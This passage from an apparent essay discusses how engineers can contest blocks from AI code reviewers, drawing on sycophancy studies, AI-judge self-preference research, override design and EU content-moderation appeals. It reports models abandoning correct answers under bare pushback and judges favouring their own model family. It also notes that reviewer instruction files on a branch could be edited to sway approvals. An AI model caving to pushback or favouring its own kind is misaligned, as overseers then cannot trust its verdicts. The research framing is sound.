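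These models are about a year old, and none of the tasks involved code. But among the companies' closed models, the more capable ones did not give clearly more faithful explanations, so newer models may well have the same problem.

Kalyvas and colleagues used a more direct test on ten older open-weight models. Each model judged a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own judgement, and then judged the edited version. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits matched human reasons more closely but changed the verdict less often. A team that coaches its AI reviewer to give reasons the way a good engineer would may therefore get reasons that are more persuasive but reflect less accurately what led to the verdict.

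The shop could run the same kind of test by adding the permission check to a scratch copy of the fix and having the AI reviewer read it again. If the reviewer still blocks the change but gives a different reason, the missing check was at most part of why it blocked the original. One run proves little because removing a comma can be enough to change a model's output, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The team would need several runs, and some harmless edits for comparison.

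None of this settles whether the block was right. In the payment example, the missing check probably led to the verdict, but the verdict was still wrong. A reviewer could also find a real flaw and give a muddled reason for it. Someone deciding a single dispute should ask whether the claim about the code is true. Whether the stated reason led to the verdict matters more to the author who wants to know what will pass next time, and to the platform team that has to repair the reviewer.

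### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

Yurrita (2023) observed in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves and look at how fair people find them, apart from any right to contest a decision.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, an invented customer whose loan application a bank had refused. Some participants read that Kim received an explanation, and some that Kim could contest the decision. Explanations made the information seem fairer, and a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Combining the two had no detectable extra effect on how fair the procedure seemed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without a right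 to contest. With one, the rating was higher but still negative, at −0.81 or −0.65 depending on the kind of appeal. Nobody in the study contested a decision, so it can't show whether an explanation would have helped Kim win.

The evidence is better on people who make decisions with an AI system's help, and some of it is discouraging. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's scores, three of which were far too low. Half the participants also saw charts of how much each qualification had counted. The charts contained visible mistakes, such as a heavy penalty for an applicant's final grade when the CV showed that the grade was above average. Yet people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, and felt that they understood the algorithm better.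 This result came from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests a risk for appeals, where a security engineer who reads the AI reviewer's account before looking at the code may find it harder to disagree.

People also don't always want explanations. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as lenders. They were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when an explanation revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A manager whose team has a target for merged pull requests might have a similar reason not to look closely at why the AI reviewer approved one.

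An explanation can be more useful if it addresses the choice a person would probably have made. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared explanations of this kind with ordinary ones. Among 628 participants, they did more to improve people's own decisions, with no loss of accuracy. For the payment fix, such a notice might read: "You may be relying on a permission check elsewhere. This review found none in the repository." That would direct the engineer to the gateway.

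Even a good notice may leave an author needing help. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviews were about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees wanted someone to help them make sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible for it.

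These studies do not establish whether a better explanation gets more wrongful decisions reversed. A software team could test this by sending the specific notice to a random half of its blocked authors and the vague one to the rest. It would then have to compare how many wrongful blocks and how many correct ones each group got lifted, since a notice that helps authors argue could also help them win when they are wrong.

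## Disputing a finding with the AI reviewer

A blocked author can usually argue with the AI reviewer first. Reconsideration takes so little effort that a team can offer it for every block. It is useful only if good arguments change the reviewer's verdict more often than bad ones do, and recent experiments suggest that this depends heavily on how the team sets up the process.

### What a reply does at Cloudflare and GitHub

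When new commits prompt another review, the coordinator in Cloudflare's system also reads the author's replies. If the author replied "I disagree", the coordinator reads the author's reasons and either closes the finding or argues back. If the author replied "won't fix" or "acknowledged", it treats the finding as closed. A finding that a person has closed stays closed unless the problem has become materially worse.

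That last rule lets authors override the reviewer without giving an argument for anyone to weigh. Cloudflare mentions no exception for critical findings, so replying "won't fix" to a correct report of a security hole would presumably remove the reason for the block at the next review. Engineers used Cloudflare's official override, "break glass", 288 times in the first month, equal to 0.6% of pull requests. Cloudflare doesn't publish a count of "won't fix" replies, so people may be setting aside far more findings than that figure suggests.

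The rule makes sense for suggestions, which aren't worth a debate. For critical findings, a team could treat the same reply as a request to whoever has the authority to override.

In August 2026 GitHub began letting people record why they are resolving a comment from Copilot. They can choose "Addressed" if they fixed the problem, "Won't fix" if they decided to live with it, or "Incorrect" if they think Copilot was wrong. The only use GitHub mentions for these answers is feedback to its product team. A team that collects them should remember that "Incorrect" is the opinion of whoever resolved the comment, often the code's author, and that nobody has to confirm it.

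Neither choosing "Incorrect" nor replying makes Copilot reconsider a comment. According to GitHub's documentation, only people can see replies to Copilot's comments, and a new review may repeat comments that someone has already resolved or voted down. The engineer with the payment fix could explain the gateway perfectly in a reply and still get the same comment again. Describing the gateway in the repository's instruction files would help more, because Copilot reads those. However, Copilot takes these files from the branch under review, so a team that counts Copilot's approvals should have a person approve any change to them.

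### When models give in to pushback

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a language model's tendency to agree with its user. An early test was the FlipFlop experiment of 2023. According to the summary in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

Current models vary much more. For *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 trials on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each trial the model had already answered a question, the user added one line of pushback, and the model answered again. Matching trials left out the pushback, because models sometimes change their answers without it.

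Six of the models also did arithmetic problems, where a change of answer is either right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six politely worded challenges, and roughly nine in ten of those replies reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched its answer without showing any working. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently and Haiku showed no working, it switched 98% of the time. Under that challenge, it was also more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

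The wording of the pushback also mattered, and its effect differed between models. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion than after no pushback, but only 5 points more often after a mild expression of doubt. For Haiku, the confident opinion added 13 points and the mild doubt added 22. A team that tests its reviewer with a single phrase could therefore get a misleading result.

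Most of these models ran without a separate reasoning step, which probably made them more likely to switch without checking. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested the effect of room to think on four small open models, using multiple-choice questions. The user challenged the models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (perhaps 70 words) before answering again, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, at least with short replies.

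Lee also gives a rule for when pushback does more good than harm. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

This is positive when *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with the longer replies. For a gate, *a* is the share of disputed blocks that are correct. If a missed defect is five times as bad as a wrongful block, *k* is multiplied by five and the threshold falls to 39%.

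Real reviewers may well fall between those two points. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates that if 10% of programs are faulty, between 35% and 59% of an AI reviewer's rejections would be of correct code, depending on how one labels the programs, so *a* would be between 41% and 65%. With Qwen's rates, bare pushback would then help if missed defects and wrong rejections were equally bad, but do harm if missed defects were five times as bad. A team would need its own reviewer's rates to know whether pushback would help.

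It would also need to know how many verdicts change without any argument. In the same study, the AI reviewer rechecked 167 correct programs it had rejected and accepted 28 of them, or about 17%. If authors' replies get wrongful blocks lifted at about the same rate, the replies may be adding nothing.

Other experiments had less encouraging results than Lee's. The two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gave up about 42% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. In *Not One Belief* (2026), which used short factual questions, empty challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can redo a calculation but can't recall a fact it never had. The payment fix is closer to the second case, since the model can't learn about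 the gateway by rereading the function.

### Making the evidence count

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared several ways of presenting the same disagreement to eight models, all of which are now old. They took questions that two models had answered differently, then challenged one model with the other's answer. Whenever the challenged model was wrong, the other model's answer was correct.

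| How the challenge reached the model | Wrong answers given up | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion from the user ("The answer should be C") | 93% | 76% |
| Full argument, as a follow-up message | 66% | 45% |
| Answer without an argument, in formal wording | 32% | 16% |
| Both arguments side by side, for the model to judge | 56% | 31% |

If these answers were blocks, the first column would show wrongful blocks lifted and the second would show real faults let through. A bare assertion would have lifted nearly every block. Side-by-side judging was best at separating good challenges from bad ones, but it left more wrongful blocks in place than a follow-up message did. A team that worries most about missed defects could use side-by-side judging by giving the finding and the author's evidence to a fresh session of the model, without the surrounding conversation.

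A reviewer can also fail by repeating its first view, perhaps partly because of its own earlier reasoning. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a written calculation containing an error, as if it were the model's own work. Under two kinds of challenge, it corrected the error in only 57% and 38% of its replies. It made fewer corrections when shown the faulty working than when shown only the wrong number. Leaving a model too little room to reason can also make it repeat its answer. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, never changed its answer when it had to reply at once. With longer replies, it abandoned 20% of its right answers and corrected 34% of its wrong ones. It also opened 80% of those longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", often while keeping its answer, so a team should check the verdict rather than the tone.

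Requiring evidence from both sides may reduce both problems. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one AI agent reviewed code and another criticised the review until they agreed. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, and the critic dropped the point. Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions so that the critic had to cite code that contradicted the review or mark its objection as only a concern. The reviewer had to answer a concern with code that confirmed or refuted the bug.

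Measured against human reviewers' comments on 100 pull requests, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.457 to 0.533. The real benefit may be smaller, because Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same pull requests, and a single reviewer without a critic already scored 0.495. Still, a team could easily adopt the rule for authors. An author who disagrees with a finding would need to point to a file, a line or a test result, and the AI reviewer would have to name the evidence that changed its verdict.

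### Whether a second model is independent

A team might instead ask a different model to review the disputed block. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly reports a certain kind of fault in 20% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so in only 4% of cases, but if the errors have a common cause, both could do so in as many as 20%.

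A second model may also favour work from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research in which AI judges favoured output from themselves, their own family or models that behave similarly. *CAREBench* (2026) found a modest effect of this kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's answers. Those answers concerned child safety, so the effect may differ for code. If it carries over, a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the code would be somewhat too likely to lift the block.

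*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), the largest study of AI tools reviewing AI-written code, offers only weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. It covers 248,641 public pull requests that AI products both wrote and reviewed. Three of the four products compared left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on pull requests from the same product than on those from others. But a small number of pull requests with very many comments accounted for most of the gap, and the number of comments on a typical pull request differed little between the groups. The groups may also have differed in size, language and type of project.

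A review with more comments isn't necessarily stricter or more accurate, and the data don't record which pull requests were faulty. Two products can run on the same model, and one product can use several. The study therefore can't show whether a product reviews its own code more leniently or misses the same faults when reviewing as when writing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose testing this by planting known faults in pull requests and comparing reviewers that run on the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one.

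In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer that could not run the program returned it either unchanged or corrected.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
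| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably but made Claude's worse, breaking 13 working programs and repairing 3. Being a different model from the writer did not by itself make it a good reviewer. Newer models have replaced both, and correcting a program differs somewhat from ruling on a block, but a team should still choose a second model for its measured accuracy on disputed blocks, not just because another company made it.

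### The payment fix, argued twice

Suppose the engineer replies only that the finding is a false alarm and permissions are fine. If the AI reviewer rereads the function, it will again find no check. The reply contains no evidence, so closing the finding would be correct only by luck. Keeping it open would be reasonable given what the reviewer knows, but the shop would go on charging customers twice.

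Now suppose the engineer links to the rule in the gateway's code that rejects a cancellation unless the caller has permission to cancel that payment. If the reviewer can open the gateway's repository and confirm that the rule exists and covers requests to the new function, it has a good reason to change its verdict, and its reply should cite the rule. If it can't open the repository, it has only the engineer's word for what the code does, and the link adds little to the first reply.

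Even with access, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the live gateway runs this version of the code, or whether the function can be reached by another route. A security engineer could check both, and it is worth having one do so before anyone lifts the block, because a mistake would let strangers cancel payments.

### When a person should take over

Reconsideration works best when the dispute is about something the AI reviewer can inspect, such as an outdated file, a line it overlooked or a test it can run. It works less well when both sides agree on what the code does but not on whether that is a fault. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites, at three levels of effort. The models rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, mostly because of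 behaviour that the project's official fix shared. Rereading the code would only confirm the behaviour, so someone who knows what the project needs has to decide whether it is acceptable.

Every combination of model and effort also accepted at least 45% of the faulty changes. The "faulty" label is debatable for 32 of the 55, because the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. But a reviewer that misses many faults shouldn't drop the ones it catches just because an author objects.

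One exchange is usually enough. If the reviewer keeps its finding after seeing the author's evidence, another round is more likely to wear somebody down than to reveal a new fact, so the dispute should go to a person. It should also go to a person if the reviewer is about to withdraw a critical finding based on evidence it can't check. The author shouldn't have to argue with the AI before appealing, particularly when customers are paying twice in the meantime.

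## Appeals to a human, and what content moderation shows about them

If the AI reviewer keeps its finding, the engineer with the payment fix needs a person to rule on it. Social media platforms have far more experience with such appeals than software teams do. Their software removes posts and suspends accounts, and millions of users object. Since February 2024, an EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has required platforms to follow a set procedure for these objections and to publish the results.

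### From a removed post to an outside ruling

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a case in which Facebook removed an artistic nude by a photographer in Czechia. In December 2025, the photographer asked the centre, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, to review the removal. The centre disagreed with the removal because the picture followed Meta's rule on blurring nipples, and it recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

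The DSA gives users rights well before that stage. Under Article 17, in the text that the Council of the EU agreed, a platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons by the day the removal takes effect. The statement must cover the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule it applied, why the post breaks it, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. It must be specific enough, as far as is reasonably possible, for the user to make that challenge. Bulk commercial spam is exempt.

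The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, as does anyone who reported a post that the platform decided to leave up. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must give a reasoned answer, and it may not decide "solely on the basis of automated means". The act requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner but sets no deadline in days.

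Users can also take the dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified, or go to court at any point. The outside body must be independent of both sides, and its members' pay can't depend on who wins. It has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. Users pay little or nothing. If they win, the platform pays the body's fees and the users' reasonable expenses. If they lose, they don't owe the platform anything unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the ruling doesn't bind them.

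To prevent abuse, the platform must warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded complaints and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. It must consider the number and proportion of unfounded complaints, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, what the person intended.

### Whether a person has to read every complaint

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the Digital Services Act's ban on purely automated decisions does not guarantee that a person will read each complaint. The act requires decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", which could mean that staff oversee the process as a whole. Its preamble also makes complaint-handling systems, rather than individual complaints, subject to human review.

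Griffin and Stallman think this reading would produce better moderation. A moderator with a long queue and a strict quota will tend to confirm whatever the software decided. Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts to study representative samples of decisions and use the results to correct the software. They would still generally let people who lose their accounts appeal to a human, because those people can lose their income too.

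The legal argument is open to doubt, because Article 20 applies the words "not solely" to decisions, and a decision that nobody has looked at seems to rest solely on automation. The argument from scale is also weaker than it first appears. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the Commission's count of about 165 million decisions that users had contested through platforms' own systems by February 2026. Reading each for two minutes would take 5.5 million hours, or about 1,500 people working full-time for two years. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators worldwide when Griffin and Stallman were writing. But two minutes is very little time, and Griffin and Stallman object to hurried readings.

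A software team would have far fewer appeals to hear than content moderators do. If authors had appealed a tenth of the 7,425 critical findings from Cloudflare's first month, and each appeal had taken 20 minutes, one or two full-time engineers could have heard them all. Studying samples is a good way to improve an AI reviewer, but it won't get the payment fix merged the same day. A company of Cloudflare's size can study samples and also hear individual appeals.

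### How often complaints succeed

Platforms reversed about 30% of those 165 million contested decisions, or nearly 50 million. The 30% isn't an error rate for moderation in general, because users choose which decisions to contest.

Outside bodies side with users more often, but their headline figures can be misleading. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. It saw the disputed content in only 2,907 cases, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Users won 88% of all decisions, mostly because of these defaults.

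| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of those reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| The platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up a reported post | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

The Berlin body User Rights has a similar problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. But where it needed restricted content from a platform, 66% of its decisions rested on missing information. In cases with a substantive legal review, it found 72.1% of platform decisions unjustified. Some of these researchers work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an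 interest in showing that outside review is needed.

The bodies may also have an incentive to favour users. Users choose which body to use and platforms pay the fees, so a reputation for favouring users could attract more work. The rule on members' pay removes only part of that incentive. Appeals Centre Europe's record gives little sign of leniency towards Meta, although its initial funding could suggest a bias in Meta's favour. It started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains.

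Because people can also complain about posts that stay up, the centre's figures cover both wrongful removals and wrongful decisions to leave a post up. In disputes over hate speech, it reversed 45% of the removals it reviewed but 70% of the decisions to leave a post up. For restricted goods, it reversed 65 of 100 removals and none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. Among the disputed cases, platforms seem to have been too lenient about hate speech and too strict about goods. If only the people who wrote the posts could complain, the centre would have seen little of the leniency. A software team that hears only from authors will likewise see little of the work that was wrongly allowed through.

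### When a successful appeal changes nothing

Many users get nothing from a default ruling in their favour. Most of Appeals Centre Europe's defaults, roughly 5,000, came from account suspensions. The centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules and waits 30 days. Some platforms reply that they can't find it, or send the text of the user's profile instead. Others argue, wrongly in the centre's view, that repeated violations fall outside the act. The centre then rules for the user without knowing what the user did.

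The problem has grown, with defaults now making up 72% of all decisions, up from roughly half when the centre published its first report in 2025. RTÉ counted more than 1,500 decisions at that time. Over three-quarters went in users' favour, and about two-thirds of those were defaults.

Platforms don't have to follow a ruling, even one based on a full review. User Rights measures how often platforms treat the content as it recommended, including cases where it agreed with the platform. The rate is 64.9% overall, but close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. A platform has some excuse for ignoring a ruling by someone who never saw the post, but a much weaker one if the platform withheld the post.

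Appeals Centre Europe has had similar trouble. It issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that monitor hate speech, but knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. It doesn't receive consistent data on this, so the true number may be higher.

Asking the platform to reconsider before any ruling is simpler and has worked better on some platforms. User Rights does this at the start of a case, when it sends the platform the user's explanation. This step ended 35.8% of completed cases without a ruling. The rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the platform makes a serious effort to reconsider.

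Appeals are slow. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to issue a decision. By then, a post about the week's news has lost most of its audience, and restoring the post doesn't bring that audience back.

### An appeal form with no room for evidence

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to RTÉ, users appeared to have no way to explain an appeal or support it with evidence. For example, someone who had lost a Facebook page couldn't attach a document to prove that they owned it.

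The engineer would be in much the same position if the AI reviewer's block came with only a "Request human review" button. The person handling the request might conscientiously confirm the block without ever having heard of the gateway.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted Meta's promises to fix its appeal form. The promised changes include a text box for explanations and room for up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The promises are legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

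Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has recorded more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate, and wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Automation is a current concern because Meta has begun to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The Commission told Ströbele Romero that accepting Meta's promises doesn't mean it has found the company's reporting system fully compliant.

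### What the Oversight Board adds

Restoring one post doesn't change the rule or the software that removed it. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, can address both. The board began work in 2020. As Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains, it reviews selected appeals and makes a binding decision on each post. It also recommends changes to Meta's rules, which Meta can reject. The board publishes its reasoning, so people whose cases it doesn't hear can see how it interprets a rule.

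In 2024, Meta adopted an Oversight Board recommendation to label content that people had created or altered with AI. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 300 recommendations since January 2021 and reports "implementation or progress" on 74% of them. The board asks Meta for proof of implementation, which makes the figure more credible, but "progress" can cover work that Meta never finishes. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company has answered, but those answers can include refusals.

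Some critics doubt that a few careful rulings can guide millions of decisions. Griffin and Stallman point out that reviewers can write their reasons narrowly enough to have little effect on later cases. Platforms also rewrite their rules so often that precedents go out of date.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) raises the more basic objection that court-like procedures can make Meta's moderation less arbitrary but don't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Abiri calls this "legal mimicry". In 2025, Meta replaced its fact-checking partnerships with a tool similar to one on X, as part of a wider policy overhaul. Meta's oversight board had no power to reverse the overhaul. It criticised the changes, and Meta promised to respond within 60 days, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

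Abiri's objection is weaker inside a company, where few people dispute the employer's right to set rules for its own code. The board's way of working is still useful to a software team. Once a month, a few engineers could pick recurring disputes, publish a short ruling on each, and change the rule or the AI reviewer's instructions. In the payment case, they might instruct the reviewer to look up the gateway's rules before it reports a missing check.

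The team should also copy the board's demand for proof. It could rerun the AI reviewer on the payment fix to confirm the finding is gone, then run it on a version with a real hole to confirm the reviewer still catches it.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

A right of appeal may not make people more willing to accept automated decisions. In *“At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants”* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment on contesting moderation decisions, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal at all. None of the appeal designs made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy to participants, or made them feel more in control, than having no appeal.

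Participants' written appeals suggest a reason. People disputed the decision itself, but they also raised questions that an appeal about one post can't settle: whether the platform should be moderating content, whether software should do it, and why the system was so inconsistent.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yurrita and colleagues' later loan experiment. A right to contest did make the procedure seem fairer there, but the participants were judging somebody else's refusal. Abiri draws on research into why people accept authority to argue that a review must be accessible and impartial and must lead to an effective remedy. A form that only promises a review offers little evidence of any of these qualities.

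Engineers may therefore stay just as annoyed with an AI reviewer after their company introduces appeals. Appeals are still worth having if they get wrongful blocks lifted, so a team should check directly whether they do instead of relying on a satisfaction survey.

### Designing an appeal for the payment fix

A team that wants a working appeal has to settle most of the same points as the DSA, though often with a different answer.

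| Choice | In the DSA | For the payment fix |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears the appeal | The platform first, then an independent body | A security engineer who didn't write the fix and doesn't run the AI reviewer |
| What that person may see | Whatever the user and the platform send | The fix, the engineer's evidence, the gateway's code and its live settings |
| Deadline | None in days for the platform; usually 90 days for the outside body | One hour for an urgent fix |
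| Status in the meantime | The platform need not restore the post | The disputed function waits; the rest of the fix can go ahead |
| Remedy | The platform must correct its own errors, but outside rulings don't bind it | The ruling clears the finding and leads to a correction of the AI reviewer |

The platform team that runs the AI reviewer understands the tool, but it is a poor choice to hear appeals because each successful appeal reflects badly on its own work, and it may know little about payments. The engineer's manager is also a poor choice, because someone under pressure to stop the double charges may find it hard to judge impartially whether the fix is safe. The platform team could reasonably have a few minutes to withdraw an obvious mistake, as User Rights allows platforms to do, before the dispute goes to the security engineer.

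A reviewer's need for access is easy to overlook. Appeals Centre Europe had qualified people and a clear procedure, but in most cases it couldn't get the disputed content. A security engineer who has to request access to the gateway's repository could spend the whole hour waiting for it. The team should grant that access in advance and let the engineer look beyond what the two sides submit.

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers in time. Ruling for the user by default is tolerable on social media partly because the platform can remove the post again. For the payment fix, an unanswered appeal should instead pass to a second named person, and the team should keep a rota so that this person is awake.

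Disputed work can often be released in part. The payment fix stops new double charges and adds a function for cancelling old ones, and the AI reviewer objects only to the cancellation function. If the rest of the fix works without that function, the engineer can move it to a separate pull request and merge the rest at once. Customers who have already paid twice wait a little longer for their money, but no one else is charged twice. The Czech photographer's case ended with a similar compromise, in which the picture was restored for adults only.

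When work can't be split or delayed, somebody may have to release it before anyone knows who is right. That calls for an override, and the security engineer hearing the appeal shouldn't declare the code safe just because the shop is in a hurry.

A successful appeal has to unblock the fix. If the security engineer writes "the gateway covers this" in a comment but the required check stays red, the engineer who appealed has won without any practical effect, as many users do against Meta. The team should therefore give the security engineer permission in the system to clear that one finding. All other checks would still apply, and a colleague would still have to approve the fix as usual.

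A good remedy also undoes the side effects of the block. In another of Appeals Centre Europe's cases, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account over a post that turned out not to be hate speech. The centre recommended restoring the post and removing the "strike" against the account, and TikTok did both. For the engineer, the equivalent of removing the strike would be removing the entry from a manager's dashboard.

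Repeated bad appeals are a smaller problem inside a company. Suspending an engineer's right to appeal, as the DSA does with persistent complainers, would leave that engineer's next wrongful block in place. The team could instead ask the engineer to have a colleague support each appeal for a while. It could also copy the DSA's rule on costs by charging the platform team for the time spent on successful appeals and never charging an author's team for a losing appeal made in good faith. That would give the platform team a reason to reduce wrongful blocks, but also to make the AI reviewer too lenient, so the team would need to measure missed defects separately.

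### Where the comparison with social media fails

Facebook and its users have different interests, and the DSA tries to protect the weaker side. But the engineer, the security engineer and the platform team work for the same employer, which loses money if the fix waits and may lose more if the fix is unsafe. The employer can order its staff to hand over the gateway's code and carry out the ruling, so the defaults and ignored decisions that the outside bodies face should be rare.

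A shared employer also makes independence harder. The DSA requires a settlement body to be financially independent of the platform, but the security engineer may report to the same director as the author. If that director has promised customers a fix by evening, the security engineer may find it hard to side with the AI reviewer. A junior author may accept a wrongful block to avoid bothering a senior colleague. The company can help by keeping appeal decisions out of both people's performance reviews.

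Colleagues can also talk to each other, whereas a Facebook user has to fit the whole case into a text box and wait. The engineer can call the security engineer and settle the gateway question in five minutes, so a formal procedure that replaced the call would make things worse. But a call leaves no record, and next month another engineer could lose an afternoon to the same finding. Whoever makes the ruling should write down what they checked and why it settled the matter, even if only in two sentences.

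The largest difference is that third parties harmed by a hateful post can often see it, report it and complain if the platform leaves it up, whereas the shop's customers can't see the payment service's code. If the security engineer wrongly clears the finding, customers will learn about it only when a stranger cancels their payments, and taking the function down won't undo the cancellations. The person hearing the appeal has to consider customers' interests without being asked, and for a change that could expose their money, it's reasonable to require a second security engineer to agree before the block is removed.

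## Who may override a block, and under what conditions

An override can release work before anyone has decided whether the block was right, for example while the security engineer is asleep or still reading the gateway's code. Because nobody has to prove the block wrong first, the team needs other limits on overrides.

### The settings of an override

The most basic setting for an override is who may use it. In May 2026, GitHub began letting administrators name individual people who may bypass a repository's rules (GitHub, 2026). Before that, they had to create a team or a role even for one person. A named person is easy to hold responsible but may be away when needed. A role such as "engineer on call" is always filled, but whoever is on call when a payments change is blocked may never have worked on payments.

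A team can also require a second person to approve an override. Google does this for direct access to many of its live services, where an employee must give a business reason and get approval from another authorised colleague. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues about Google's methods, warns that a two-person rule has little value unless the second person can say no. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or someone standing over their desk. The chapter suggests letting the approver take doubts to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

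Many systems prompt people for a reason when they override a block. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* explains how an administrator can choose people who may bypass an approval policy in urgent situations. They must enter a reason, and GitLab logs the event. According to the company's design notes, *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies*, the bypass is meant for emergencies in which a change has to merge before all the required people have approved it.

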